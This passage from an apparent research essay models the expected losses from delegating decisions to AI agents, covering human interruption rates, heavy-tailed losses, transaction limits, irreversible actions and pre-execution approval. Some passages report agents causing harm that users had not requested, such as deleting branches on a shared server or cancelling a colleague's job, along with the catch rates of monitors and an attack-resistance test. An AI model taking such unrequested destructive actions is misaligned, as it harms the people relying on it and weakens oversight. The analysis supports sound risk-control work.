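
#### What experienced users do

Anthropic found that people supervise its coding agent differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the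 agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The two trends have opposite effects on the catch rate, and the study doesn't show which is larger. It also compares users with different levels of experience, so it cannot show how the same people respond when errors become rarer. Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from users changing a default setting that required manual approval.

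*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, also finds that users remain active. They interrupt the same agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns and object to or correct its work after about 46% of prompts. They do so about as often when they leave all the coding to the agent. Most of these corrections come after the agent has finished a turn, when users can still fix a draft program but can no longer stop a payment.

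People also seem to check more carefully when the choice looks important. In Anthropic's August data, users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but approved nearly all its requests to take individual actions. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, but it is less useful against mistakes in carrying the plan out, such as deleting a shared folder that the agent takes for a test copy.

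### Losing the ability to step in

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise an error, and they may lose it if they rarely do the work themselves. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, estimates how much of the work people must continue to do to maintain their skill:

share of cases = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from its failures, and γ is how quickly skill fades without practice. As failures become rarer, people have fewer chances to learn from them, so the share of cases they must keep rather than delegate rises. Bauer puts this share at 75% for software development, where he puts the failure rate at 30%, and at 92% for radiology, where he puts it at 10%. If the failure rate in software fell to 3% and the other values stayed the same, the share would rise to about 97%, leaving only about 3% of cases to delegate.

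These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If people also learn from checking correct output, the radiology figure falls to 67%. The values for learning and forgetting are rough calibrations, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Some evidence suggests that people's skills fade when they rely on AI. Bauer cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI in some procedures, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the procedures they did without it. Afterward, they found one in 22.4%. The study was observational, and other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall.

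Fading skill lowers the catch rate and raises the delegation limit. If people who seldom practise need twice as long to make a decision, c doubles, and so does the limit, c/p. The company then has a reason to delegate decisions with twice as much at stake, just as it would if the AI's error rate had halved.

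## Losses dominated by rare large events

Two agents can make the same number of errors, with the same typical cost, and still have very different expected losses if one of them occasionally makes an error that costs thousands of times more than the rest. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when such rare, very large errors account for much or most of the total. The average loss per error then depends heavily on the largest possible loss, so giving an AI system access to larger payments can raise that average even if almost every error stays small.

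### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define it by a formula equivalent to

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m

The left side is the probability that a loss X exceeds the amount x, m is the smallest possible loss, and α is the *tail index*. Each time x rises tenfold, losses above x become 10^α times rarer. For example, losses above $10,000 are a tenth as common as losses above $1,000 if α is 1, about a third as common if α is 0.5, and about 1/32 as common if α is 1.5.

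The average loss is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1. With a minimum loss m of $1 and an α of 1.5, it is $3. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Grouping losses into tenfold ranges, such as $1 to $10 and $10 to $100, shows why. Losses in each range are ten times as large as those in the range below, and 10^α times rarer. With an α of 0.5, each range adds about three times as much to the average as the one below it, so the sum grows without limit. The sum is finite with an α of 1.5 because each range adds only about a third as much as the one below it.

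### How a cap changes the average

No company can lose an infinite amount, so real losses have a ceiling. If the smallest loss is $1 and no loss can exceed C, the average is

S = α / (1 − α) × (C^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − C^(−α))

for any α other than 1. When α is 0.5, this simplifies to the square root of C. Raising the largest possible loss from $10,000 to $1 million then raises average severity from $100 to $1,000, and errors must become ten times rarer to keep the expected loss per decision the same. When α is 1.5, the same change raises the average by about 1%.

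| Tail index | Average, losses up to $10,000 | Average, losses up to $1 million | Fall in errors needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $1,000 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | $35 | $145 | 4.2 times |
| 1.0 | $9.20 | $13.80 | 1.5 times |
| 1.2 | $5.05 | $5.62 | 1.1 times |
| 1.5 | $2.97 | $3.00 | 1.01 times |

With an α of 0.5 and a cap of $1 million, half of all errors cost less than $4, while the most expensive 1% account for 91% of the total loss. With an α of 1.5, the most expensive 1% account for only about a fifth of it.

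When α is below 1 and the cap is high, average severity grows roughly as C^(1−α). Expected loss per decision then rises if

(1 − α) × growth rate of the cap > rate of decline of errors

If errors halve every ten months, as incidents per unit of AI use did from 2023 to 2025, expected losses rise only if the cap doubles in less than five months when α is 0.5, or in less than three months when α is 0.7. When α is well above 1 and the cap is already high, raising the cap by any amount can offset only a little of a fall in errors.

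The condition applies when only the largest possible loss grows and small errors cost the same as before. A company that moves its agent from $100 refunds to $1 million payments raises the cost of every error, so average severity grows in proportion to the stakes, regardless of the tail index. Most companies probably do some of both, adding a few large decisions while their agents keep making small ones. For them, the tail index largely determines how much the added decisions affect average severity.

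### Why a run of small losses misleads

A company rarely knows the tail index of its losses, and may average the losses it has seen. If losses are heavy-tailed, that average is usually too low. Suppose again that α is 0.5, the smallest loss is $1 and the largest possible is $1 million, which makes the true average $1,000. The table shows what a company would typically observe.

| Errors observed | Median of the observed average | Chance that it is below $1,000 |
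|---|---|---|
| 10 | $34 | 91% |
| 100 | $280 | 76% |
| 1,000 | $890 | 57% |

Across all companies, the observed averages still average out to the true value, because the few companies that have already suffered a very large loss observe an average far above $1,000. A lighter tail reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With an α of 1.5 and no cap, the average of a large sample is too low about two-thirds of the time, though usually by a small amount. Chen and Wang point out that if the true average is infinite, the sample average may never settle, however many losses a company observes.

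Better AI makes expected losses harder to estimate because it leaves fewer errors to learn from. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a month and its error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The company now sees about ten errors a month instead of 100, and its expected monthly loss falls tenfold, from $100,000 to $10,000. But the loss it records in a typical month falls about 80-fold, from $28,000 to $340, because most months no longer include a very large error. In the company's records, errors would appear to have become cheaper as well as rarer, so it might raise the agent's payment limit.

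### Are AI losses becoming more heavy-tailed?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents show "signs of thickening tails". Besides the Air Canada chatbot's invented refund policy and the solar company's lost contracts, they cite lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 that accuse AI companies of causing deaths. They expect that each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because many of those who died were young and the defendants are rich.

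Larger records are weak evidence of a change in severity, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses. Among n Pareto losses with a minimum of $1, about one will exceed x when n × x^(−α) equals 1. The largest loss is therefore typically around

n^(1/α)

AI incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If severity had not changed, the largest loss of the year would typically have grown 16-fold with an α of 0.5, sevenfold with an α of 0.7, fourfold with an α of 1 and 2.5-fold with an α of 1.5. This growth would occur even if each use of AI had become less likely to cause an incident.

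The increase from one passenger's discount to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than any of these factors. But the chatbot case became famous because of the court's ruling and was probably not the costliest AI error of its year, so comparing it with the largest claims of 2025 overstates how much the largest losses have grown. More lawsuits also make a very large claim more likely, and Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Many of these claims are unresolved, so their final cost is still unknown.

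Even a real rise in severity need not come from a thicker tail. Every loss might have grown by the same factor, or the cap might have risen because people gave AI more consequential work. A thicker tail in the strict sense means a lower α, which dollar figures could reveal. With an α of 1, 10% of losses above $100,000 also exceed $1 million. If α fell to 0.7, that share would rise to 20%, whatever the number of incidents. Reliably telling the two shares apart would take about 200 losses above $100,000 in each period, and no public collection has that many with reliable amounts.

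Trout and colleagues present heavy-tailed losses mainly as a danger for insurers to prevent. They warn that when one loss can exceed all the others combined, each new policy can add catastrophic risk faster than it adds premiums to cover it. The cases they cite support the narrower conclusion that people now rely on AI where an error can cost tens of millions of dollars or contribute to a death.

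### Bank and cyber losses as comparisons

Researchers usually estimate the tail index, α, from the largest losses alone. The most common method, the Hill estimator, divides each of the k largest losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For losses of $20 million, $5 million, $2 million and $1 million, the average logarithm is 1.32 and the estimate of α is 0.75. A common variant, which divides by three instead of four when averaging, gives 0.57. Estimates from a few losses are very rough, and even large datasets contain only a few large losses.

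Banks' operational losses, which come from mistakes, fraud and failed systems, are probably the closest established comparison for errors by AI agents. Chen and Wang cite Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of data that the Basel Committee collected in eight lines of business. The tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, though only two were significantly so. When the largest possible loss rises from $10,000 to $1 million, average severity more than quadruples with an index of 0.7 but rises by only 11% with an index of 1.2.

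Estimates for cyber losses are lower. Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the index between 0.6 and 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports estimates below 1 across business sectors for losses between 2008 and 2020. Other technological failures have similar indices, which are 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and can be 1 or lower for cost overruns in IT projects.

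The newest estimate covers cyber events that hit several organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. Insurers' records often omit the part of a loss below the deductible or above the policy limit, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, weighted by year. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which implies a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. The researchers expect an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data about once every 206 years, at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion.

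Victim counts are a rough substitute for dollars, since Henderson and colleagues assume that two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. Many cyber losses come from attacks rather than mistakes. The comparison with AI errors is closer for events such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty software update and is among the largest events in their data.

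#### The dispute over infinite averages

Many of these estimates imply an infinite average loss, even though the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang defend such models because the models often fit the data better than those with a finite average, and they argue that a bounded sample cannot rule out an infinite average. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also defends these models but acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution. An analyst can instead cut the distribution off at some maximum loss, or make it decline faster beyond a certain size.

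Sometimes the data suggest an upper limit on losses. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives the example of German flood losses from 1980 to 2013. Most of the yearly losses fit a Pareto distribution, but the largest 15 grow more slowly than it predicts, and the fitted maximum is 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Other data show no such slowdown. For a set of large marine liability claims, the estimated tail index ranges from about 0.9 to 1.25, so it is unclear whether the average loss is finite.

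Chen and Wang warn that imposing a maximum can give varying or even misleading results. In the square-root example, where α is 0.5, an analyst who assumes a maximum of $1 million will get an average ten times as high as one who assumes $10,000, even if they agree about every past loss. An infinite average in the fitted model is best treated as a sign that past losses are not enough to determine the average and that somebody must find out how large a loss could be. For an AI agent, a company can often do this by checking what the agent has access to.

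### What AI data do not yet show

Nobody has published a tail index for losses from AI errors, because no public dataset records enough of them in dollars. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyse in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The largest category was malicious use, with 567 incidents, while 314 involved failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to unintended errors. The tracker rates the severity of ten kinds of harm on ordered scales. These ratings can rank incidents, but a tail index depends on how much more a severe incident costs than a minor one, and the ratings don't show whether that is ten times or 10,000 times as much.

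*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents as negligible or minor and only three incidents as substantial, so its ratings give almost no information about the worst cases.

*RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, and the number of reports per incident follows a power law. But this number measures publicity rather than losses. A chatbot's embarrassing answer can receive more coverage than a costly billing error that a company settles privately.

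Insurers' claims would be better evidence, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no histories of closed claims exist yet for AI agents. For now, tail indices for AI losses have to come from comparisons with other fields. The bank and cyber figures make an index near or below 1 plausible, but an agent that can only issue $100 refunds has a light tail by construction.

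### Modelling AI losses without data

Some researchers borrow distributions from similar activities. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, simulates a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. At each stage, AI does better most of the time but has a small chance (about 2% in forecasting) of failing in a different and possibly extreme way. In one version of the simulation, switching every stage to AI lowers the average cost or delay from 13.0 to 11.8 units and the chance of exceeding 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63 units.

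In that simulation, bad outcomes become rarer and the worst ones become worse, while the average improves. In a second version, which represents each stage as a series of working and failed states, AI increases the average loss as well as the extremes. These results follow from the tails that Perrier assumed, so they show only what could happen. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes how such tails could arise if a small change pushes an AI system past a threshold and causes a sudden, much larger failure. It has no data either, and the size of the tail depends on how widely the underlying conditions vary.

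### Training agents to fail in forecastable ways

A company that tests its agent on a few thousand cases may never see the failure that matters most. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast it. They give each case a continuous risk score for how close the AI came to failing, so cases without a failure are also informative. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores and extend it to the much larger number of cases expected in use.

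The forecast goes wrong if the worst cases in use are of a kind missing from the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts from real users that a public dataset labels as toxic, and scored each model by the probability that its response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tested, just as the average of a few losses can be too low.

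Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the AI itself until the forecast became accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of cases at random into a small group representing testing and a large group representing use. They forecast the worst scores in the large group from the small one and adjusted the AI to reduce the error. Making the AI riskier could also make the forecast accurate, so they applied only adjustments that would lower a case's risk score. In a trial with a fixed split and without this safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure on new cases rose from 11% to over 50%.

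In one of their two main experiments, which resembles an honest mistake, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Its risk score was how far it fell short of the best possible result. Only about 0.15% of layouts contained traps, so a test group of 96 layouts usually had none, while a group of 1,920 had about three. Training with the researchers' method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and the worst shortfall on new layouts by more than two thirds. Ordinary training for better results improved the forecast about as much, by a factor of 15, but reduced the worst shortfall less. When the researchers also corrected each forecast for its remaining bias, the squared error fell by a factor of 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training.

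The other experiment used a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks designed to defeat it. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast alone. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely, by about the same amount.

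These results suggest that a developer can make rare failures easier to anticipate without making them more severe. But the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly artificial tasks, and new cases of the same kinds as those in training. The training also needs a large collection of realistic cases, which a company entering a new field may lack. The method forecasts a risk score, so a company would still have to work out how much money the forecast failure could cost.

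#### Lowering the worst losses directly

Other methods try to reduce the worst outcomes but do not make them easier to forecast. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) trains an AI to lower the average loss in the tail, and estimates that average by fitting a curve to losses above a high threshold. The average is finite only if the tail index is above 1. For losses like those in the cyber studies, a developer would first have to set a maximum loss, and that choice would strongly affect the estimate.

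Checks before an action takes effect can also remove large losses. Xu and colleagues assigned a possible loss to each of 1,000 recorded coding tasks by real agents, using fixed rules and public cases. A policy that intervened only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a check cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. It reviewed 19% of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction by reviewing 51%. Charging more accurate insurance premiums left the worst losses unchanged, because premiums only determine who pays. The dollar amounts are hypothetical, so the ranking of the policies is more credible than the size of the reduction.

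### What limits on transactions and permissions do

Limiting what an agent may do can prevent the largest losses, and it doesn't require estimating the tail index. Suppose the tail index α is 0.5 and an agent can make payments of up to $1 million, so that the average error costs $1,000. If the company sends every payment above $10,000 to a person, the agent's average error costs $100. This lowers expected loss per delegated payment as much as making errors ten times rarer. If the sizes of all payments follow the same distribution as the losses, people handle fewer than 1% of payments. People also make mistakes, so the company's total loss falls by less than 90%.

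If the agent may still start a larger payment but the bank releases only the first $10,000, the average error costs about $189 instead of $100, because errors that would have cost more than $10,000 still happen and now cost exactly $10,000 each. Albrecher and Beirlant give the formula that insurers use for a policy limit, which adds up the probability that a loss exceeds each amount below the limit. With an α of 0.5 and no other ceiling, the formula gives an average of 2√C − 1, or $199 for a limit of $10,000.

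With an α of 1.5, either kind of limit would change the average by only about 1%. A company that does not know its tail index can still justify a limit, because the limit costs little if the tail is light and removes most of the expected loss if it is heavy.

Companies tend to raise their limits as agents improve. If α is 0.5 and a company raises its limit tenfold when errors become ten times rarer, average severity rises about threefold, so the expected loss per decision falls by about two-thirds. The company would have to raise the limit more than 100-fold to increase the expected loss.

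Limiting each action does not limit the total loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000 of goods, while the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. Six agents could exceed that amount while each stayed within its own limit. The paper proposes a shared ledger that records the possible loss from every order and blocks any order that would take the total over the company's limit. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about a single customer-service agent whose many small refunds could add up to a large loss. It recommends a second limit on the agent's total refunds and says the team responsible for the agent's conversations should not set either limit alone.

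Limits in dollars also don't cover harm that has no price. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that there is no defensible exchange rate for converting an exposed customer record or a breach of regulations into dollars, and that choosing one hides a value judgement. Permissions can limit such harm directly, for example by limiting how many records an agent can open. An agent that can open only the record of the customer it is serving cannot expose a million records by mistake, whatever its payment limit. The company has to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, because an agent with a strict payment limit may still have permission to delete the whole customer database.

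## Errors that cannot be undone

If an agent deletes a customer database, restoring it takes an hour's work when the company has a backup, but the same mistake could put the company out of business when there is no other copy. The average severity of errors therefore depends on how often people can reverse them, as well as on how much is at stake.

### How recovery enters severity

Suppose people notice and reverse a share q of harmful errors, at a cost of r each, and every other error causes the full loss, M. Average severity is then

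S = q × r + (1 − q) × M

and the expected loss per decision is

p × S = p × (q × r + (1 − q) × M)

Suppose an agent that updates customer records makes a harmful error in 5% of its decisions. Staff reverse 99% of these errors for $10 each, and the rest cost $10,000 each. The average error costs about $110, so the expected loss is about $5.50 per decision. The company then lets a better agent, which errs in only 0.5% of its decisions, delete records permanently. Nobody can reverse these errors, so each one costs $10,000 and the expected loss is $50 per decision. Errors are ten times rarer, but the expected loss is about nine times as large. To keep it at $5.50, the new agent would have to err about once in 1,800 decisions, or 91 times less often than the old one.

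A small change in the mix of actions can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, 0.8% were irreversible. If every action had the same error rate and the costs above, that 0.8% would account for about 42% of the expected loss, and doubling the share of irreversible actions would raise the expected loss by about 42%.

Small changes in the recovery rate also matter when it is high. If q falls from 99% to 98%, average severity rises from $110 to $210, which cancels almost all the benefit of halving the error rate. Many agents may have recovery rates much lower than 99%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions. Even fewer offered a way to undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Companies can still rely on their own backups and banks for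 recovery.

### Degrees of reversibility

Many errors become harder to reverse with time. Suppose a bank will return a mistaken payment within 24 hours, and staff are equally likely to notice an outstanding error in any hour. If they take five hours on average, they notice 99% of errors in time. If they take ten hours on average, they notice 91%. With the same costs as before, average severity then rises about tenfold, from $92 to $916. If staff check less often as errors become rarer, they could therefore raise severity as well as the error rate.

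Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify a person |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
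| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

Restoring data does not undo its disclosure, because people may already have read or copied it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release.

Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A method that compared and merged the versions of the file removed only the agent's edit, but it left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, the agent created a database table and somebody added a row to it.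 Deleting the table also deleted the row, even though the database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted. Reversing an error therefore tends to destroy more work as people build on it.

Companies may also misjudge which actions they can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to draft classifications for 536 software tools. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 as irreversible. Sufi then rated a sample of 148 tools, again with AI assistance, and agreed with the draft on only 75. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi rated the tool as less reversible than it was in the draft. One co-author's review cannot establish which ratings are right, but the disagreements suggest that the classes are difficult to apply consistently.

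### Prevention and correction

Severity in Nagaraj and Lee's version of the bank formula, magnitude × (1 − recovery), matches the recovery formula without the cost of repair. They calculate recovery as

recovery = chance of detecting the error in time × chance of repairing it once detected

If a company detects 90% of errors in time and can repair 90% of those, it recovers 81% of the harm. Perfect repair would raise that only to 90%, because the company would still miss a tenth of the errors. If nobody can repair the harm, the company recovers none of it, even if it detects every error in time.

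Banks hold capital to absorb unusually large losses, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that no such reserve can offset irreversible harm. Capital works because later income can make up for lost money, but no payment can make a leaked dataset secret again. Nagaraj and Lee also count irrevocable payments as irreversible harm, which is less convincing. A company that sends $1 million to the wrong account can cover the loss from its reserves even if it never recovers the payment. The argument is strongest for harms that money cannot repair, such as exposed medical records or a death.

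Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, under certain assumptions, only prevention can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit. In their example, a company wants the worst 1% of its agent's sessions to lose no more than $2,500 on average. In the most dangerous scenario they consider, about 0.594% of all sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is therefore at least

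$50,000 × 0.594% ÷ 1% = $29,700

This loss is about 12 times the limit, even if the company prevents or reverses every other loss. In the simulation, the average is about $148,000 because many of the transfers are much larger than $50,000. The cheapest acceptable solution makes about 99% of these transfers impossible, even though prevention costs more per unit than review or repair in the model.

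The theorem compares ways of controlling an agent that attempts harmful transfers at a given rate. A more reliable agent could also meet the limit, but in the simulation it would have to make harmful transfers about 60 times less often. The scenarios include attacks, but the calculation is the same for honest mistakes.

The theorem also assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, because better review and repair cannot reduce a harm they can neither stop nor undo. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about monitoring agents over time. If a harmful action takes effect instantly and monitoring cannot change how often it occurs, adding monitors does not change the chance that it happens at least once.

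### Approval before execution

Companies can avoid this result by requiring approval before an action takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks some share of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss in their example falls by the same share. Review would have to block about 92% of the transfers to reduce the $29,700 minimum to $2,500, and about 98% to reduce the simulated $148,000 loss to that amount.

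The catch rates in Anthropic's August tests fall short of that. The paid testers' 13.6% would lower the minimum only to about $25,700, and the automated check's 89% to about $3,300. Adding the testers to the check would hardly help, because they refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, leaving a minimum of about $3,100. Bank transfers differ from coding commands, and a finance team that approves a few large payments would probably do better than testers who approve dozens of routine requests.

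Anthropic also examined real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database would typically rate a 7. Harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

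Approval works only if the reviewer can tell what the action will affect. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent prepares to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another example, a user tells an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picks the one with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague. A reviewer who reads only the proposed command could easily miss either mistake.

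Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory confirmation step or a settlement delay as prevention, because either one changes what the agent can do alone. Approval before execution is therefore consistent with their theorem, but unlike a fixed limit on payments, it lets through any mistaken payment the approver fails to notice. A delay helps only if staff can detect the error and respond before the delay ends. Holding payments for one hour does little when staff take five hours on average to notice a mistake.

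*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends requiring more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair. This suits companies that cannot remove an agent's permission without losing most of its usefulness. They can reserve careful review for the few actions that need it, which should also help reviewers stay attentive.

### Repeated exposure

Even a very rare irreversible error becomes likely over enough decisions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, state this as a formal proposition. If each of N decisions has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible loss, then

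chance of at least one irreversible loss = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance is about 10% over 100,000 decisions and 63% over a million.

Shu and Wei assume that p stays above a fixed minimum as the number of decisions, N, grows. If p instead falls faster than N grows, the risk declines. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p, so the growth condition with severity held constant determines whether it rises or falls.

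They conclude that AI systems should have no authority to carry out decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure or selling very large financial holdings. They also warn that human approval may be a formality if people have little time, poor information and no good alternatives.

#### Losses that end the process

Some errors are so costly that the company cannot continue. If each decision has a probability p of causing such a loss, the chance of surviving n decisions is

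survival = (1 − p)^n

Averages can be misleading when losses cannot be undone. Suppose a business has a 90% chance each year of doubling its money and a 10% chance of losing everything. Its expected wealth grows by 80% a year, but it has an 88% chance of failing within 20 years. The average is high because the few businesses that survive become extremely rich.

Survival over many years depends on whether the risk shrinks. Let h be the initial yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which fatal errors occur. If the error rate declines at a continuous rate d and the number of decisions grows at a rate g, the hazard shrinks at a rate of d − g. The total hazard over all future years is h / (d − g), so

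long-run survival = exp(−h / (d − g))

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by a net 10% a year, the company has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the hazard stays at 1%, that chance is zero, even though the company has a 99% chance of surviving each year. The table shows how survival depends on the net rate of decline.

| Net decline in hazard, d − g | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Long-run survival |
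|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| 5% a year | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 2% a year | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| 0 | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| −5% a year (hazard grows) | 88% | 11% | 0 |

A company's chances of avoiding disaster over ten years are similar whether or not its hazard is shrinking, but over 50 years they are very different. A company that has avoided disaster for a decade therefore has little evidence about which case it is in.

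If a company's hazard of fatal errors started at 1% and doubled each year, as the number of AI incidents roughly did from 2023 to 2025, its chance of surviving five years would be about 64%. Growth that fast cannot continue for long, and few AI incidents threaten a company's survival, so this example only illustrates how quickly the risk can build up.

A one-off safeguard is more valuable when the hazard is already shrinking. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and its net decline is 10% a year, halving the initial hazard raises the company's chance of long-run survival from 90% to 95%, the same benefit as doubling the rate of decline. If the hazard is constant, halving it only doubles the average time before the company fails. Making a fatal action impossible removes its hazard, however many decisions the company delegates later.

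The hazard may also stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Nagaraj and Lee show that its lowest level then sets a minimum chance of irreversible loss. If the hazard never falls below 0.1% a year, the chance of a fatal error within 50 years is at least 4.9%. The chance of survival still tends to zero in the long run, but at a constant 0.1% a year it takes almost 700 years to halve.

### The value of waiting

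A company can postpone an irreversible decision until it knows more about its agent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this flexibility has value even to somebody who cares only about the average outcome, and Henry reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness that people could develop now or later, but could not restore if they developed it and then discovered that it was worth more than they thought.

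In economics, *quasi-option value* is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it arises when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose an agent that permanently deletes old records would save a company $100,000 a year for three years, but there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would destroy records worth $1 million. Delegating now has an expected net gain of $100,000 ($300,000 − 20% × $1 million). The company could instead spend the first year testing the agent on copies of the records, and delegate only if the agent is sound. If the tests would reveal any flaw, the company has an 80% chance of saving $200,000 over the remaining two years, for an expected gain of $160,000. Waiting is better by $60,000, even though the company gives up a year's savings.

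The result depends on the loss being irreversible. If the company could restore the destroyed records for $10,000, it would do better to delegate immediately and stop after the first year if the agent proved flawed. Its expected gain would be about $258,000.

#### The cost of delay

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, deferring costs $100,000. The tests give the company a 20% chance of avoiding a net loss of $800,000 ($1 million minus two years' savings), so the information is worth $160,000 and the company should wait. If waiting cost more than $160,000, perhaps because customers left for faster rivals, the company should delegate now.

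More reliable agents reduce the value of waiting, but higher stakes can restore it. If the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 5%, the information is worth only $40,000, and the company should delegate immediately. If the possible loss also rises to $5 million, the information is worth $240,000, and waiting is again the better choice.

The $160,000 is the quasi-option value, which *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes as the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to wait. In investment theory, option value is the net benefit of waiting and learning, which is $60,000 here. A company that mistook the $160,000 for the net benefit would overstate the case for delay.

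Waiting is less useful if the company learns little. If its tests detect the flaw only half the time, the expected gain from waiting falls to $80,000, and delegating now is better. But waiting may help even without tests if agents are improving. If the chance of a flaw halves every ten months, it falls from 20% to about 9% in a year. Delegating the better agent for the remaining two years then has an expected gain of about $113,000, slightly more than delegating now.

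The original results apply to all-or-nothing decisions. When people can choose how far to commit, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept lower benefits in one period for higher benefits in another. Companies can often delegate in stages, for example by letting the agent delete a few hundred records that they could manage without. This keeps more of the savings than a full delay would and still provides some information.

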